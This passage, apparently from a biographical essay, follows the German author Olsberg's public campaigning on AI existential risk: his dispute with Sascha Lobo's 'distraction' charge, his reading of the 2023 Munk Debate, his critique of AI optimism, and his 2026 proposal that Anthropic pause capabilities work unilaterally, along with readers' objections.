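Heil also confronted Olsberg with a warning by Sascha Lobo, a German writer on digital subjects, that it suits AI companies to focus on speculative future risks because this distracts people from present ones. AlgorithmWatch, which examines the social effects of automated systems, has made a similar charge. It argues that companies in the twentieth century sowed doubt when faced with unwelcome science and the threat of regulation, whereas the big AI companies flood the debate with potential future risks.

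Olsberg told Heil that he understood why people distrust Elon Musk and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, when they warn of a catastrophe, since both were doing everything they could to create the danger and might be warning about it for business reasons or to seem important. But in May 2023 more than 200 well-known scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, had also signed a statement that ranked the danger with nuclear war and pandemics. Olsberg said that Lobo had called such people "useful idiots", and he found this arrogant. He would rather discuss the arguments than people's motives.

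The signatures are good evidence that many of the warnings are sincere. But Lobo's charge, as Heil reported it, is about who benefits from the attention, and a sincere warning can still be useful to a company. Olsberg's demands answer this charge better than his list of names does, because a company that talks about distant dangers to avoid regulation today would gain nothing from a moratorium on its most valuable product.

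### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued at the Munk Debate, a Canadian public event, that AI research and development poses an existential threat. LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed them. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion, and 92% said they were prepared to change their minds. Olsberg expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily, but when he skipped to the end of the video, he found that support had fallen to 61% in the final vote. The organisers later corrected this to 64%.

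Olsberg looked for the reasons in a 2023 forum post, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Mitchell had dismissed the danger as ungrounded speculation. LeCun had granted that superintelligent AI was possible but said nobody would be stupid enough to build an unsafe one. Olsberg suspected that Mitchell's harder line made LeCun look moderate. Bengio and Tegmark agreed on almost everything, so neither could make the other look moderate by comparison. He suggested that Bengio might have done better alongside a far more pessimistic AI theorist, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky.

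He also thought the sceptics had been easier to follow, because the idea that people have always feared new technology is familiar, while instrumental goals need explaining. He concluded that campaigners must show why such rules of thumb mislead in an unusual situation, and that they should begin with a framework they can keep returning to, for which he would have used his game of dominance.

The vote is weak evidence for any of this. The voting system had broken down, so people voted later by email, and it was unclear how many did. Olsberg admitted that the shift could be random and called parts of his analysis highly speculative. In a later comment, he still maintained that the debate had gone badly. He wrote that if you warn people that their building is on fire and even a few then decide to stay, you have lost. This comparison assumes that the danger is real, which was the question under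 debate.

One reader thought that LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points and saw the post as a sign that LessWrong was an echo chamber. Olsberg conceded that he was biased. Bengio corrected an error in the comments. Olsberg had listed 10–50% as Bengio's estimate of existential risk, but the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. This criticism was more damaging for a writer who wants to inform the public, because the error concerned the distinction between powerful AI and catastrophic AI, on which his argument depends.

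### Against optimism

Olsberg said in that discussion that the probability was certainly above 1%, which he considered high enough to worry about, but he gave no exact figure of his own. He used similar reasoning in *The benefits and risks of optimism (about AI safety)*, published in December 2023. He was responding to the researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who had founded the initiative AI Optimism and argued that AI is easy to control.

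Olsberg used "optimism" to mean a tendency to give good outcomes more weight than their probability justifies, and bad outcomes less. He owed his career to it. Twenty publishers rejected his first book and nobody wanted the next two, but he carried on, and the fourth was *Das System*. If that had failed too, he would have lost little more than his spare time. He thinks the same attitude is dangerous in aviation safety, in deciding whether to eat an unknown mushroom, and in the race to AGI. He still welcomes optimism about particular research projects in AI safety, because a failed project wastes only time and effort.

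Belrose objected that she and Pope used the word differently, to mean a belief that alignment really is easy. This is a strong objection, since Olsberg had said he would leave their specific arguments to better-qualified critics. If they are right, the catastrophe he fears is unlikely and their confidence needs no psychological explanation. Olsberg replied that when the facts are very uncertain, people's hopes influence their probability estimates. Another reader pointed out that fears can do the same, and Olsberg accepted that he might count as a "doomer" and be overly cautious. He thought it better to be too cautious than not cautious enough. That depends on how much people would lose by waiting, so his faith in specialised AI matters a great deal to his case.

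In the same post, Olsberg wrote that he had been much more optimistic two years earlier about his ability to persuade Germany to acknowledge the risk, and that he now found it increasingly difficult even to try.

### Can one company pause alone?

Olsberg was still campaigning in 2026, and this time he addressed a company directly. On 4 June Anthropic published a blog post about recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems design and train their own successors. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that Claude now wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, according to Fortune (2026). They thought the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced development, as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. But Anthropic argued that it could not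 pause on its own, because less cautious developers would carry on. In *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, the campaign group ControlAI said it considered the wording deliberately vague.

Olsberg thought the argument plausible at first sight but fundamentally wrong, because it ignored how other people might react. The decision to hold back Mythos had already caused a stir among governments. He acknowledged that the decision could look like publicity before the company's stock market listing, but believed real concern was the main reason. In *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* he imagined Anthropic going further. It would stop improving its models' abilities for, say, three months, put all its resources into safety and let outsiders verify this. It would also declare that there was a significant risk of accidentally creating an uncontrollable AI, and ask its competitors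 to join in.

He expected this to put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders had said they would stop if the others did. Meta, Musk's company xAI and the Chinese developers might refuse, but he doubted that they could catch up much in three months. Investors might even trust Anthropic more, since its refusal to let the US military use Claude for every legal purpose seemed to have helped the company.

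Several readers disagreed. One thought that a company could make such a gesture only once, and that it was very unlikely to set off a global pause. In this reader's view, Anthropic would do better to keep its lead and use it to influence governments. Another pointed out that Mythos had posed a specific danger that outsiders could easily understand, and argued that a pause over vaguer fears, followed by a restart without much progress, would send a weaker signal. This second reader expected a pause to work better later, once more researchers at more companies were worried.

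Olsberg replied that if a clever enough AI can solve alignment, whichever company leads will solve it that way, because no company wants to lose control of its own AI. If alignment is really hard, he argued, it makes no difference who "pushes us over the cliff". His reply leaves out the case that matters most to Anthropic's argument, in which alignment is difficult and only a careful developer could manage it, so it matters a great deal who is ahead. Olsberg admitted that a pause might achieve nothing, but saw no better idea. He added that, as a father of three, he found it hard not to write much more emotionally.
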